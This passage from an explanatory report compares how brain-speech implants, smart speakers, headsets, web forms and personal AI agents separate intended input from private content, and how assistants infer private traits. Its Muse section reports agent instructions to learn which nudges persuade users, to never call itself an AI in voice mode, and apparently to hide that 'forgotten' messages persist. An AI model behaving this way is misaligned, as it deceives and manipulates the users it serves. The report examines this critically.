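Even a keyword unlock that never made a mistake would have to process private speech to find the keyword. In T12's test, the system decoded every sentence and withheld the result at the last step, so the private words existed inside the computer, where a software fault or a log file could expose them. A safer design would use a small detector that can recognise only the keyword, and leave the main decoder off until the detector finds it. Voice assistants that wait for a wake word face the same problem with sound.

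Once the keyword unlocks the decoder, it picks up stray thoughts along with the message. This is a particular problem for inner speech because people also use it to work out what to say. Someone answering an awkward question might silently try "I don't want to see her" before settling on "I'm a bit tired today". A person speaking aloud can keep the first version private, but an inner-speech BCI receives both as silent sentences after the keyword, and the decoder has no obvious way to tell which one the user wants to send. Letting the user approve the text on a screen before the synthetic voice reads it out would help, provided that nobody else can see the screen.

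The lock also doesn't change what the electrodes record. During the real-time test, T12 silently said 40 sentences without the keyword, and the system was supposed to keep them off the screen. The recordings are now in the public archive, where anyone can run a decoder on them without the lock. These sentences aren't private, because the researchers chose them and the participants consented to sharing the data. But a home system that stored its signals would keep the user's own silent sentences in the same way.

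Filtering the stored signals would not solve this. Attempted and silent words share the same patterns, so removing the patterns that carry silent words would also remove the ones the BCI needs. The system could instead use the motor-intent signal to keep only recordings from moments when the user was trying to speak. That might work for a BCI based on attempted speech, if the signal proves reliable in everyday use. A BCI based on inner speech would have to rely on the keyword to decide what to delete, so a false unlock would save a private thought and a missed one would erase something the user meant to say.

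## How everyday devices tell an intended command from everything else

Kunz and colleagues tested their silent keyword live on one person, in 80 trials. Consumer devices in millions of homes have used gates for years. A smart speaker waits for its wake word, a headset for a pinch of the fingers and a web form for a click on "submit". These devices work with sound, gaze and typing instead of brain activity, but they also have to separate input the user meant for them from everything else, and researchers have had far more chances to measure their errors.

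### How a wake word works

A smart speaker's microphone picks up all the sound in the room, and a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri" marks a request. Speakers usually detect the wake word in stages, because a detector small enough to run all day makes too many mistakes on its own.

Apple describes four stages for Siri. First, a small detector on a low-power chip analyses sound as it arrives, holding it in a short buffer. It divides the trigger phrase into seven phonemes of three parts each, and continually estimates whether the sound matches one of those 21 parts, silence or background noise. Engineers set this detector to miss very few real requests, so it also lets through sounds that only resemble the phrase. A larger model then rechecks the same snippet more strictly. On personal devices such as iPhones, a third model compares the voice with phrases the owner recorded during set-up,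 which helps Siri ignore similar-sounding words, such as "cereal", spoken by somebody else in the room.

The last stage examines the whole request. After a real trigger, people usually say something like "what time is it?", but after a false one the microphone may pick up "let's go grab lunch". One of Apple's checks counts the rival transcriptions that the speech recogniser produces, because background talk tends to produce more. Another uses the transcribed text to detect when people are talking about Siri instead of to it.

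A gate protects less if part of it runs on a company's servers. For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues gained full access to an Amazon Echo's software and found that it scored possible wake words from 0 to 1. When a score exceeded 0.57, the speaker turned on its light and began sending audio to Amazon. The threshold dropped to 0.43 during music or a call, presumably because the wake word is harder to detect then.

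Amazon's servers then checked for the wake word again with a more powerful model. If they didn't find it, the Echo stopped sending audio within a second or two. By then Amazon had at least one or two seconds of audio, starting about half a second before the supposed wake word. The second check limits how much private speech leaves the home, but it can't keep all of it there, because the servers need the audio to run the check. In 2020, Apple, Google and Microsoft also checked in the cloud. Apple's system now runs entirely on the device if the hardware is recent enough.

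### How often speakers wake by mistake

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television, including *Gilmore Girls* and *Narcos*, to seven smart speakers and used a camera to record when the speakers lit up. They ran the test twice in the US and twice in the UK. They counted a mistake whenever a speaker lit up and the subtitles didn't contain its exact wake word.

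The headline figure of 0.95 false activations an hour comes from one speaker and one show, an Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. Across all 12 shows, the worst speaker in the US tests ran Microsoft's Cortana and had 54 different false activations, about one for every two and a half hours of television. Most false activations lasted only a few seconds, but on some devices one in ten lasted 10 seconds or more, long enough to record a couple of sentences. Unclear speech and foreign languages seemed to cause more mistakes, so people with strong accents may have more of their conversations recorded.

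Schönherr and colleagues played 13 days of English-language television, news and speech recordings to 11 smart speakers. Apple's HomePod woke by mistake 8 times, Google's Home Mini 16 times, an Echo with the wake word "Alexa" 99 times, and Microsoft's Cortana 197 times. The HomePod mistook "a city" for "Hey Siri", and the Echo mistook "a lesson" for "Alexa". About half of the mistakes also got past a second check in the cloud, though the share varied by wake word, and this can mean uploading ten seconds of speech or more. Microsoft's cloud check let through only 8 of Cortana's 197 mistakes.

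The two studies' results for the HomePod differ sharply. Dubois and colleagues counted 51 false activations in less than half as much audio. The studies' methods probably explain some of the gap. Schönherr's team replayed each suspicious snippet ten times and kept only those that woke the speaker again. Dubois's team kept every false activation, and most of them recurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs. Because a sound that wakes a speaker once may not wake it again, a short test can easily miss false activations.

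Even the worst of these rates is far better than any rate researchers have shown for a thought keyword. The 134 hours contained just over a million words. If a phrase averages five words, the Cortana speaker woke by mistake about once in 4,000 phrases. The 80 live trials of the silent keyword were too few to rule out a false unlock rate of one in 14. At the Cortana speaker's rate, someone who silently says 1,000 phrases a day would have a false unlock about every four days. This is only a rough benchmark, because television differs from household conversation and manufacturers have changed their detectors since 2020.

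### The settlements over accidental recordings

Users sued Google in 2019, alleging that Google Assistant devices recorded them when nobody had said the wake word and that outside contractors received some of the recordings. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) says they also objected to receiving targeted advertising as a result. Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026) describes the wake word as a "privacy-preserving gate" that allegedly failed.

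In October 2026, a judge gave final approval to a $68 million privacy settlement over Google Assistant, though Google denies wrongdoing. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. People whose conversations a device recorded by mistake can expect about $2 to $10 each, while people who bought a device can expect $18 to $56.

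Apple agreed to a similar $95 million settlement over Siri in December 2024. It paid about $8 per device to 2.19 million claimants in January 2026, as Levine (2026) reports in *Apple $95 Million Siri Privacy Settlement*. Because both cases ended in settlements, they provide little evidence of how often the devices recorded by mistake.

### Guessing without a wake word

Repeating the wake word before every request is tiresome, so manufacturers would like people to need it only once per conversation. The device then has to guess whether the next remark is a request. In *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues at Apple (2024) tested whether a language model could make this guess. About 1,300 people worked together on tasks such as crossword puzzles and asked a voice assistant for help. Human annotators marked which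 remarks were for the assistant. The model received a transcript of the first request and up to eight possible transcripts of the next remark, and estimated whether that remark was also for the assistant.

When the team set the best version to miss 10% of real follow-up requests, it accepted 4.8% of the remarks people made to each other. When they set it to miss only 5%, it accepted 16.7%. The recordings contained about four such remarks for every request to the assistant, so private conversation would make up about 18% of everything the device accepted at the first setting and about 41% at the second.

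Wagner, Churchill and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models*, explored dropping the trigger phrase. Combining the sound of the voice with a transcript reduced errors by up to 39% compared with the transcript alone. But any system that uses a transcript to detect commands must run speech recognition first, so the device has to transcribe a private conversation before it can filter it out.

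### Opening the microphone by touch

A button removes most of the guesswork about when someone wants to speak to a device, but the microphone still picks up whatever is said next. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. The microphone opens when the wearer touches an icon or when the assistant starts a conversation, for example to remind them to drink water.

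Over six months, the assistant failed to match 6% to 7% of requests to anything it could do. Of 3,030 different examples collected from these failures, 70.56% were not meant for the assistant, including background television and remarks to other people in the room. If the same share applied to every failed request, between 4% and 5% of all requests would be unintended. The true figure could be higher, because this estimate leaves out stray speech that the assistant mistook for a valid command. These numbers cover both ways of opening the microphone, so they don't show how many failures began with an accidental touch.

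### Looking and pinching

Apple's Vision Pro headset tracks the wearer's eyes continuously because people select things on its display by looking at them. People also look at things they don't want to select, so the wearer confirms a choice by pinching finger and thumb together. Apps receive no gaze data before the pinch, and afterward they receive only the wearer's selection.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) found a way around this gate in *GAZEploit*. In a video call, the headset shows other people a lifelike avatar whose eyes move like the wearer's. The researchers showed that someone watching the avatar could work out what the wearer was typing on the virtual keyboard. According to the project page, *Remote Keystroke Inference Attack by Gaze Estimation from Avatar Views*, the method used the direction of the avatar's gaze and how wide its eyes were open.

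When people type with their eyes, their gaze jumps from key to key and pauses on each. 9to5Mac reports that the method detected 96.8% of keystrokes, and that 85.9% of the moments it flagged were real keystrokes. For every 100 keystrokes, it would find about 97 and falsely flag about 16 more. These figures are for detecting a keystroke, which is easier than identifying the right letter.

Apple fixed the problem in visionOS 1.3 by hiding the avatar whenever the wearer uses the virtual keyboard during a call. According to heise online's *Vision Pro*, the attack was carried out only in the laboratory and no users were harmed. The fix protects typing, but at other times the avatar's eyes still give callers some idea of where the wearer is looking.

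The wearers in this attack meant to type their passwords, and the pinch correctly registered that, but they didn't mean to share the passwords with the other people on the call. A gate that only detects whether an action is deliberate can't prevent this kind of leak, because it doesn't control who receives the information.

### Text that nobody sent

On a web form, the submit button marks what the user wants to send. But scripts on the page can read the text as the user types it, so unsubmitted text goes uncollected only if the website's owner and the companies whose scripts it uses choose not to collect it.

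In *Leaky Forms*, Senol, Acar and colleagues (2022) checked how often the 100,000 most popular websites send out what users type into a form before the form is submitted. They extended a crawler that DuckDuckGo, a search company, had built to study online tracking. The crawler filled in email addresses and passwords without submitting the forms, and the researchers looked for those entries in the data each page sent out. They ran ten crawls in May and June 2021.

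Trackers collected email addresses before the form was submitted on 1,844 websites (1.8% of the total) when the crawler visited from the EU and on 2,950 (3.0%) when it visited from the US. MediaPost's *Email Addresses Are Collected Before Consumers Submit Web Forms, Study Says* reports that most of the addresses went to known tracking domains, though 41 of the domains were not on any popular blocklist. On 52 websites, scripts that record visitors' sessions also collected passwords, apparently by accident. All 52 cases have been resolved since the researchers reported them.

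Unsent text is probably the closest everyday equivalent of the draft sentences that an inner-speech BCI might pick up. Someone can type an angry reply and then delete it, but a script could already have copied it. Senol and colleagues looked only for email addresses and passwords, so their counts don't show how often websites collect other unsent text.

### Muscle signals

Muscle-signal devices fall between buttons and brain implants. Meta's wristband detects the electrical activity of muscles that move the hand, so the wearer can control a device with small finger movements. AlterEgo, a silent-speech wearable that began as an MIT research project, detects faint activity in the muscles used for speaking. Both makers say their devices register only deliberate signals.

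Muscle sensors should pick up less private content than electrodes in the brain, because most thoughts never produce a command to the muscles. But people drum their fingers and gesture while they talk, so a wristband still has to distinguish commands from other movements. The boundary is less clear for silent speech. In the study of mu rhythms and imagined speech, one participant's jaw and lip muscles were slightly active even when the participant only imagined saying syllables. If this is common, a sensitive enough device could pick up some inner speech.

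The best-known tests measured how well these devices work when people are trying to use them. In 2018, the MIT team reported about 92% accuracy for ten people using a small vocabulary for arithmetic. In 2025, Meta's researchers reported that people wearing the wristband could write about 21 words a minute by making handwriting movements. Neither figure measures how often a device would respond to something the wearer didn't mean as a command. Researchers could measure this by asking people to wear the device through an ordinary day without giving any commands, and counting how many commands it registered.

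### Which gates could work for an implant

Everyday devices identify an intended command by a separate physical act, a learned phrase or a statistical guess about intent. These methods differ most in how much private content the device has to process before it can decide whether to accept a command.

| What marks intent | Example | What the device processes first | How private content got through |
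|---|---|---|---|
| Physical act | Touching a smartwatch | Almost nothing | The open microphone picked up other talk |
| Physical act | Pinching on a Vision Pro | All eye movements | The avatar's eyes revealed typing |
| Physical act | Clicking "submit" | Everything typed | Scripts read the form early |
| Learned phrase | Saying "Alexa" | All sound in the room | Similar sounds woke the speaker |
| Statistical guess | Follow-up speech | A transcript of the conversation | The model accepted remarks to other people |

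A physical act gives the clearest evidence of intent. In the three failures above, private content leaked after the gate had opened or by a route the gate didn't cover, not because a device misread the act. An implant with a push-to-talk button would have the same weakness as one with a thought keyword, because stray thoughts could still reach the decoder once the gate was open.

However, many people who need a speech BCI can't press a button. Some can use their eyes, as T15 does when he looks at an on-screen switch to turn on cursor control. But people also need their eyes to look at things, which is why the Vision Pro uses a pinch to select items. Someone who can't pinch might select an item by looking at it for a set time, such as one second, but the system then has to infer whether a long look was a choice or just interest.

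An attempted hand movement might be a better substitute. The electrodes in the upper part of T12's area 6v recorded information about hand movements, so a decoder could in principle treat an attempt to squeeze the hand as a click. Intent would still be inferred from brain activity, but people rarely try to squeeze a hand by accident while thinking in words. Researchers would need to test how often these accidental attempts occur over a normal day, particularly in users who also control a cursor with attempted hand movements.

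Wake-word engineering is easier to apply to a thought keyword. An implant could use staged checks like Siri's, without sending anything to the cloud. But implants have much less data to learn from. Companies can train a wake-word detector on recordings of many speakers, whereas T12's decoder had to learn the keyword from her own brain activity. A thought keyword may also unlock the decoder when the user is only thinking about the word, which doesn't happen with a spoken wake word like "Alexa".

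A voice assistant has to transcribe a follow-up remark before it can guess whether the remark was meant for it, because the guess depends on the words. In BCIs based on attempted speech, the motor-intent signal is largely the same whatever the word, so a gate could use it to block inner speech without decoding what the person was thinking.

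## How assistants that infer preferences learn private facts

An assistant that learns its user's preferences may infer an illness or a pregnancy that the user never mentioned, even if it receives only the requests, bookings and emails it is supposed to handle. This differs from a smart speaker recording a conversation by accident, where the device takes in sound it should have ignored. A gate that checks whether the user meant to send something can't protect a private fact that someone could work out from messages the user did mean to send.

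### From choices to wants, and from wants to traits

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from what the person does. Write θ for what the person wants and a for an action the assistant observes. Bayes' rule gives:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(θ), the prior, is how likely the want was before the assistant saw the action. P(a | θ) is how likely someone with that want would be to act this way. To calculate it, researchers often assume that people tend to choose what suits them best but sometimes don't:

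P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β U_θ(a))

U_θ(a) is how much option a is worth to someone who wants θ, and β measures how reliably people pick the better option. If β is zero, they choose at random, so their choices reveal nothing about θ. If β is very large, they always choose the best option.

Suppose a traveller can book a cheap hotel with a fan or a more expensive one with strong air conditioning. To someone who needs a cool room, the cheap hotel is worth 0 and the expensive one 3. To anyone else, the cheap hotel is worth 2 and the expensive one 1. The parameter β sets how consistently people choose the option they value more. With β = 1, someone who needs a cool room books the expensive hotel 95% of the time, and anyone else does so 27% of the time. If one traveller in 20 needs a cool room, a single booking at the expensive hotel raises the probability that the traveller needs one from 5% to about 16%.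 With β = 2, travellers choose more consistently, so the same booking is stronger evidence and raises the probability to 31%.

Wants have causes, and some of those causes are private. Many people simply sleep badly in the heat, but others need a cool room because they have a condition, such as multiple sclerosis, that can make heat hard to tolerate. If z is a private trait that affects the booking only through the want, then:

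P(z | a) = Σ_θ P(z | θ) P(θ | a)

To continue the invented example, suppose 10% of people who need a cool room have such a condition, compared with 1% of everyone else. If the assistant estimates a 16% probability that the traveller needs a cool room, the probability of the condition is 2.4%. If further bookings raise the first probability to 95%, the second rises to 9.6%. An assistant that identifies a preference exactly therefore has all the information the preference gives about its causes, even if nobody programmed it to look for illness.

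One preference rarely establishes a private fact, but several together can. Suppose a bowel condition affects 2% of people, and 40% of those who have it look up public toilets before every trip, compared with 2% of everyone else. The behaviour is then 20 times as common among people with the condition. Suppose the same percentages apply to always booking an aisle seat near the toilet. In a group of 10,000 people, these rates give the following numbers.

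| What the assistant has seen | People with the condition | People without it | Probability of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| One of the two habits | 80 | 196 | about 29% |
| Both habits | 32 | about 4 | about 89% |

Neither habit disclosed the condition. After the first, the person probably didn't have it.

The jump to 89% requires the two clues to be independent, meaning that both among people with the condition and among people without it, those who look up toilets are no more likely than others to book aisle seats. Real habits often overlap. Parents of toddlers might do both. If, among people who look up toilets, those with the condition were only twice as likely as those without it to book aisle seats, the probability would be 45%. An assistant that treats overlapping clues as independent will be too confident, and may infer that a healthy person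 is ill.

### What language models infer from ordinary text

Language models can infer private facts about someone without explicit probabilities, because they have learned from large amounts of text which traits and habits go together. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a model could do this correctly using only patterns in other people's data. What others have shared therefore exposes even people who keep their own information private.

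*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. The models were given comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked about the writers. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) lists the eight attributes tested: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, birthplace and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. Neither anonymising the text nor the training meant to make models behave well effectively protected the writers.

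The survey points out that people can make the same inferences, so language models only speed up an existing risk. This is true, but much of the protection came from how long those inferences took. Few people would spend an evening reading a stranger's old comments to estimate their income, whereas a company can run a model on millions of accounts.

People generally know that strangers will read their Reddit comments, but conversations with ChatGPT feel more private. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied 1.24 million ChatGPT messages. It found that 34.5% contained personal information, and that the typical user had volunteered some within the first 14% of their history. The researchers removed the messages flagged as openly stating the user's demographics, then asked an open-weight language model to infer each user's country,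 gender and age bracket from the rest.

They scored the guesses with F1, which combines how many members of a group the model finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group. The maximum is 1. The average scores, weighted by group size, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, all well above those of simpler methods. The first 5% of a user's history already contained most of the information about country and gender, so limiting an assistant's memory to a few weeks of conversation would do little to protect these two traits.

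The model's accuracy differed widely between groups, which the averages don't show. It mistook half of the women for men, and about a quarter of Nigerian users and half of Pakistani users for people from other countries, often Americans or Britons. It didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. The gender score was still as high as 0.76, probably because the sample contained more men and a weighted average counts larger groups more. People in the smaller groups keep more of their privacy, in a sense, but an assistant that relied on these guesses would treat them as if they belonged to a different group.

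More intimate conversations can reveal much more. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) looked for 21 attributes, including clinical and socioeconomic ones. In the most extreme case, a model correctly inferred 15 of them from one ordinary conversation, without any trick questions designed to draw the person out. That case is weak evidence of how much most people reveal, but someone describing a crisis has good reason to mention their job, family, money and medication, and is unlikely to be thinking about what those details reveal together.

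Assistants increasingly keep summaries of past conversations, so the summaries need testing for what they reveal, as well as the conversations. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a test for agents with lasting memory. After every five sessions, a separate model receives all the summaries so far and fills in 24 items about the user, choosing from a list of values for each or answering "undetermined". The model doesn't see its earlier answers, so an early guess can't influence a later one. If it fills in more items correctly as the sessions go on, the memory must have become more revealing.

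The paper's subtitle calls the problem "a self-reinforcing privacy loop". In one possible version, an assistant brings up something it remembers, the user feels understood and says more, and the new details go into the next summary. Staab and colleagues had already raised the more sinister possibility of chatbots that ask harmless-looking questions to extract personal information. The loop would not require that intent, because an assistant that is simply pleasant to talk to could have the same effect.

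### Assistants that act without being asked

In these studies, the user starts each conversation. The personal agents that OpenAI and Meta released in September 2026 also work between conversations and across any accounts the user connects. In *Introducing dots*, OpenAI describes its agents, called Dots, as "always-on agents built to handle everything". They were first available on OpenAI's more expensive plans, and the $20-a-month plan now includes them too, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

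A new Dot has limited access to its user's tools. When Voorhees (2026) set one up, as he describes in *OpenAI's Dots*, it had its own virtual computer but needed his permission to use his other tools, which it requested as his tasks required. He found the requests natural and well paced. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, however, a Dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory and then learns how its user likes to work. The permission requests therefore cover only new sources of information, because the Dot already has whatever ChatGPT has worked out about the user.

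ChatGPT's memory has come to depend less on what people ask it to remember, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) explains. When memory launched in 2024, ChatGPT mostly saved a detail after a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In 2025, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past conversations and picks out useful context on its own. The 2026 version builds the whole memory system on this process and also covers "implicit preferences". For example, someone who mentions living near San Francisco should get local suggestions without asking.

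OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with a plan for a trip to Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the usual tourist sights. With memory, it builds the trip around wildlife photography, avoids restaurants with cramped seating for people eating alone, and notes that the user's need for air conditioning is "unusually strict". The second plan is much better, but it also relies on the kind of preference in the hotel example, and anyone reading it might wonder why the user needs air conditioning so much.

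OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and keeps up with changes over time. These criteria are reasonable, but they don't cover whether the memory reveals more than the user would want. A system could improve on all three by building a more detailed profile of the user.

Users can inspect and correct some of what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that users can edit and a list of sources that may appear below an answer, showing which chat, file or email contributed to it. But the summary may omit details that are "unsuitable for the summary" or that come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually, and the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but users might reasonably not realise that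 it leaves the source in place.

Meta's Muse goes further in inferring what people want, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which analysed the agent's internal instructions. Every hour, Muse, which had 4 million users at the time, updates files on its user and on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The files cover how people met, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in the user's social group. The instructions direct Muse to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to learn which prompts work on them, such as "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

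Meta did not dispute these findings. It says that Muse remembers what matters to its users to help them, that it doesn't share the data with Meta's advertising system, and that each user decides how much access it gets. Users can also open and read the files, which show more than ChatGPT's summary does, though TIME doubts that most users know this. The instructions show what Meta wants Muse to infer, but not how often its inferences are correct.

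Other instructions encourage closeness that could contribute to a disclosure loop. They tell Muse to strengthen its relationship with the user by picking up on inside jokes, and never to call itself an AI in voice mode. Users can ask Muse to forget something, but the message where they mentioned it may remain. The instructions appear to forbid Muse from telling them this.

An assistant may still be able to infer a stated fact after deleting it completely. If the traveller in the earlier example told an assistant about the bowel condition and then had it forget, the two habits would still imply a probability of about 89% that the traveller has the condition. To bring that down to 29%, the assistant would have to forget one of the habits as well, and most users wouldn't know to ask for that.

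### Information that leaves its setting

People tell their doctor things they wouldn't tell their employer, so it makes little sense to call a fact simply private or public. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built her theory of contextual integrity on this observation. On her view, information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. To judge a flow, we need to know who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A GP can share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist in confidence, but sharing it with the patient's manager violates the norms of medicine.

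Personal agents make these norms harder to follow because they bring together information from many settings. An agent with access to someone's email, calendar and messages might hold a letter from a clinic, texts about a quarrel between cousins and a draft for a client. It obtained all of these legitimately, but it would cause harm if it used the clinic's letter to explain to the client why a meeting has to move.

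The theory also explains what is wrong with Meta's reply about people who don't use Muse. The company told TIME that Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share". Only the user makes that choice. The friend who wrote the message was confiding in one person, and the message became an entry in a file that software updates every hour.

Inferred facts are harder for the theory to handle because nobody sent them. If an assistant works out a bowel condition from travel bookings, it has drawn a medical conclusion, which falls under strict norms, from information shared under relaxed ones. Under the norms for bookings, the assistant could treat the diagnosis like a seat preference. It seems better to apply the norms for medical information, since exposure does the same harm however someone learned of the illness. But then the assistant has to detect that it has inferred something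 medical, and a system that only predicts which seat to book may never represent the condition explicitly.

People also agree little so far on what a personal agent may infer about its user, partly because Dots and Muse are only a few months old, whereas medicine developed its norms over centuries. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) studies how users react to inferences about them and which controls they want. Such research can show what people expect now, but those expectations might shift simply because people get used to the products, and norms that follow whatever companies already do wouldn't protect anyone.

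One way to test whether an agent respects these norms is to look at the messages it sends to other people. *InferPriv* (2026) uses a second language model to act as a curious recipient. This model receives only the outgoing message, without the user's memories, the original task or a list of possible answers, and makes up to three guesses about the private attribute behind it. A guess counts only if it names the underlying reason and is about the writer rather than a relative, so guessing that the writer needs transport or wants a particular meal isn't enough.

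A message can reveal a private fact without using any word that a search for forbidden words would catch. Suppose an assistant knows that its user has diabetes and writes to a hotel for them. "Please put a small fridge in the room" has many possible explanations. "Please make sure the fridge stays between 2 and 8 degrees" strongly suggests medicine, and insulin would be a good first guess. The vaguer request protects the user's privacy better, but the hotel might then supply a fridge that freezes the insulin.

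With three guesses, a model will sometimes be right by luck, particularly about common attributes, so a fair comparison would also have it guess from messages written by an assistant that didn't know the private fact. Testing single messages probably understates the risk, because a hotel chain or an employer may receive dozens of messages from the same person's assistant and could combine the clues in them.

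### How similar this is to reading the brain

Assistants that infer preferences from behaviour use the same mathematics as systems that decode speech from the brain. The assistant looks for the wants that best explain a person's actions, giving more weight to common wants, much as the decoder looks for a likely sentence that fits the neural signal. Both try to infer a hidden cause from evidence that the person may never have meant as a message.

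Assistants that infer preferences can make the same kind of mistake as speech decoders. When a chat log contains little information about its writer, a model's assumptions about typical users can fill the gap, as the language prior does in a speech decoder. This may be why the model in Zaman and Garimella's study misidentified so many Pakistani users as American or British. In both cases, the output seems to reveal something about the person, but much of it comes from the model's prior assumptions.

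The similarity is weaker in how much control people have over the signal. People can decide not to type something, use a different account or leave their email disconnected. In ChatGPT, they can also open a temporary chat that neither uses nor adds to memory. Someone with a speech implant has no similar way to keep their inner voice away from the device. However, controlling each action doesn't let people control what their actions reveal together. Few people could predict which of their habits point to a medical condition, and nobody can stop booking, buying and writing altogether. People who appear in someone else's Muse files have even less control, since the signal about them comes from another person's account.

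Researchers can check an assistant's guesses about traits such as age or country by asking people for the answers. This is why attribute inference has accuracy scores and the decoding of free thought has none. Inferences about unspoken goals are harder to check. Suppose an assistant infers that its user wants a new job and starts suggesting vacancies. If the user applies for one, the inference may have been right, or the suggestions may have created the wish. An assistant that measures its success by what people do next can't distinguish between these cases.

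Assistants that infer preferences also capture a different kind of content from speech decoders. A speech decoder picks up a passing thought, such as a number in a silent count, which may not represent what the person believes. An assistant can infer a trait such as a chronic illness from old emails, and because the trait can stay true for decades, the inference remains useful to an insurer or an employer long afterwards. The person needn't have been thinking about the trait and may not even know about it. For example, someone's habits could point to an illness before a doctor has diagnosed it.

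Assistants are therefore more likely than today's implants to infer something before the user is aware of it, a failure that is still mostly speculative for brain decoders. Muse's instructions give a modest example. Users may be well aware of a goal they "have not said out loud", but few people know the hour at which they are easiest to persuade, and anyone else who learns it gains some power over them.

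This difference in content affects how we should measure leaks. The formula for speech BCIs, I(S; Z | M), leaves out whatever the intended message reveals. If the signal consists entirely of messages the user meant to send, the formula therefore gives zero, even when a model can infer an illness from them. For assistants, we also need to look at what a series of messages reveals together:

I(M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ; Z)

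The total amount an assistant learns about a user across messages can be large even when each message alone reveals almost nothing. We should subtract whatever the user openly stated, since they chose to share it. A filter that checks each message separately can't reduce the remainder, because every message passes.

### Ways to infer less, and what they cost

The simplest alternative to inferring a preference is to ask. An assistant that asks "do you need a cool room?" learns what it needs for a booking, and the user can say yes without giving a reason. Asking also avoids some wrong guesses. But questions take up the user's time, and an assistant that asked about every detail would be less useful than a booking form. The requests from his Dot didn't bother Voorhees, though he had used it for only a few days. A badly chosen question can also reveal an inference. "Shall I request a fridge for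 your insulin?" would alarm a user who had never mentioned insulin.

Asking users what they want can still reveal why they want it. Someone who says they always need a cool room gives the assistant the same clue as someone whose bookings show it. But a user who is asked knows what the assistant has learned, and can decline to answer. Deleting the answer after the trip would protect them further, though they would have to answer the same question next time.

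Developers can also rule out whole categories of inference. OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks it to. This should keep most diagnoses that people mention in passing out of the memory. It does less to keep out clues to a diagnosis, such as a preference for aisle seats, because they aren't health details themselves. A stricter rule could exclude every preference that correlates with illness, but that would cover much of ordinary life, including food, sleep, exercise and travel. The assistant would forget the preferences that make it helpful to someone who is ill. It is similarly hard to decide when an inferred diagnosis legally counts as health data.

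Removing obvious identifiers gives only limited protection. Staab and colleagues found that models could still infer personal attributes afterwards, as did Zaman and Garimella. Meta directs its agents to remove names and other identifying details before they share lessons about how to persuade people. This makes sense for a general lesson about late-night nudges, but much less sense for a detailed story about one person's family.

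Keeping settings apart is more promising, because it limits how many clues an assistant can combine. ChatGPT has a project-only memory, which stops chats inside a project and chats outside it from drawing on each other. A user could keep travel in one project and work in another. If each project held one of the two clues about the bowel condition, neither clue would raise the probability above 29%. But this separation would also prevent ChatGPT from detecting that a work trip clashes with a hospital appointment, which is the kind of problem people want an agent to catch. It also requires users to sort their chats into projects before they know which combinations are revealing.

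An assistant that ran entirely on its owner's phone or computer could still infer an illness, but the company that made it wouldn't receive the profile. Dots and Muse both run in the cloud, where an agent can keep working when its owner's devices are off. Voorhees found that his Dot could use his Mac only while the ChatGPT app was open on it, and could connect to only one Mac at a time. A model small enough to run on a phone would also usually be less capable than the largest models in a data centre.

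Encryption might provide some of the same protection without moving the agent. Meta told TIME that it plans to offer an option that would prevent even the company from reading a user's Muse data, though it wasn't yet available in October 2026. Neither encryption nor local processing would hide what an agent reveals in the messages it sends on its user's behalf. The hotel would still receive the request about the fridge and could infer something private from it.

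## Consent, user control and stored recordings

People who get a speech implant agree to brain surgery, months of training sessions and the storage of recordings, often before anyone knows how well the decoder will work for them. This is harder to reverse than connecting email to an assistant, which a user can undo the same day. A single consent form works reasonably well for the surgery, because surgeons can describe the risks in advance, but poorly for the recordings, because what they reveal depends partly on decoders that nobody has built yet.

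### What the participants in the inner-speech study agreed to

All four people in the study by Kunz and colleagues gave informed consent and enrolled in BrainGate2, a clinical trial approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and several ethics boards. One participant, T16, also agreed that the researchers could publish photographs and videos of her.

In July 2025, Kunz and colleagues put 10.8 gigabytes of recordings in a public archive. According to their accompanying notes, the participants had consented to data sharing. The files identify people only by codes such as T12. Participants worked in blocks of 20 to 50 sentences, and the team recorded nothing during the rests between blocks, which should keep most idle thought out of the files.

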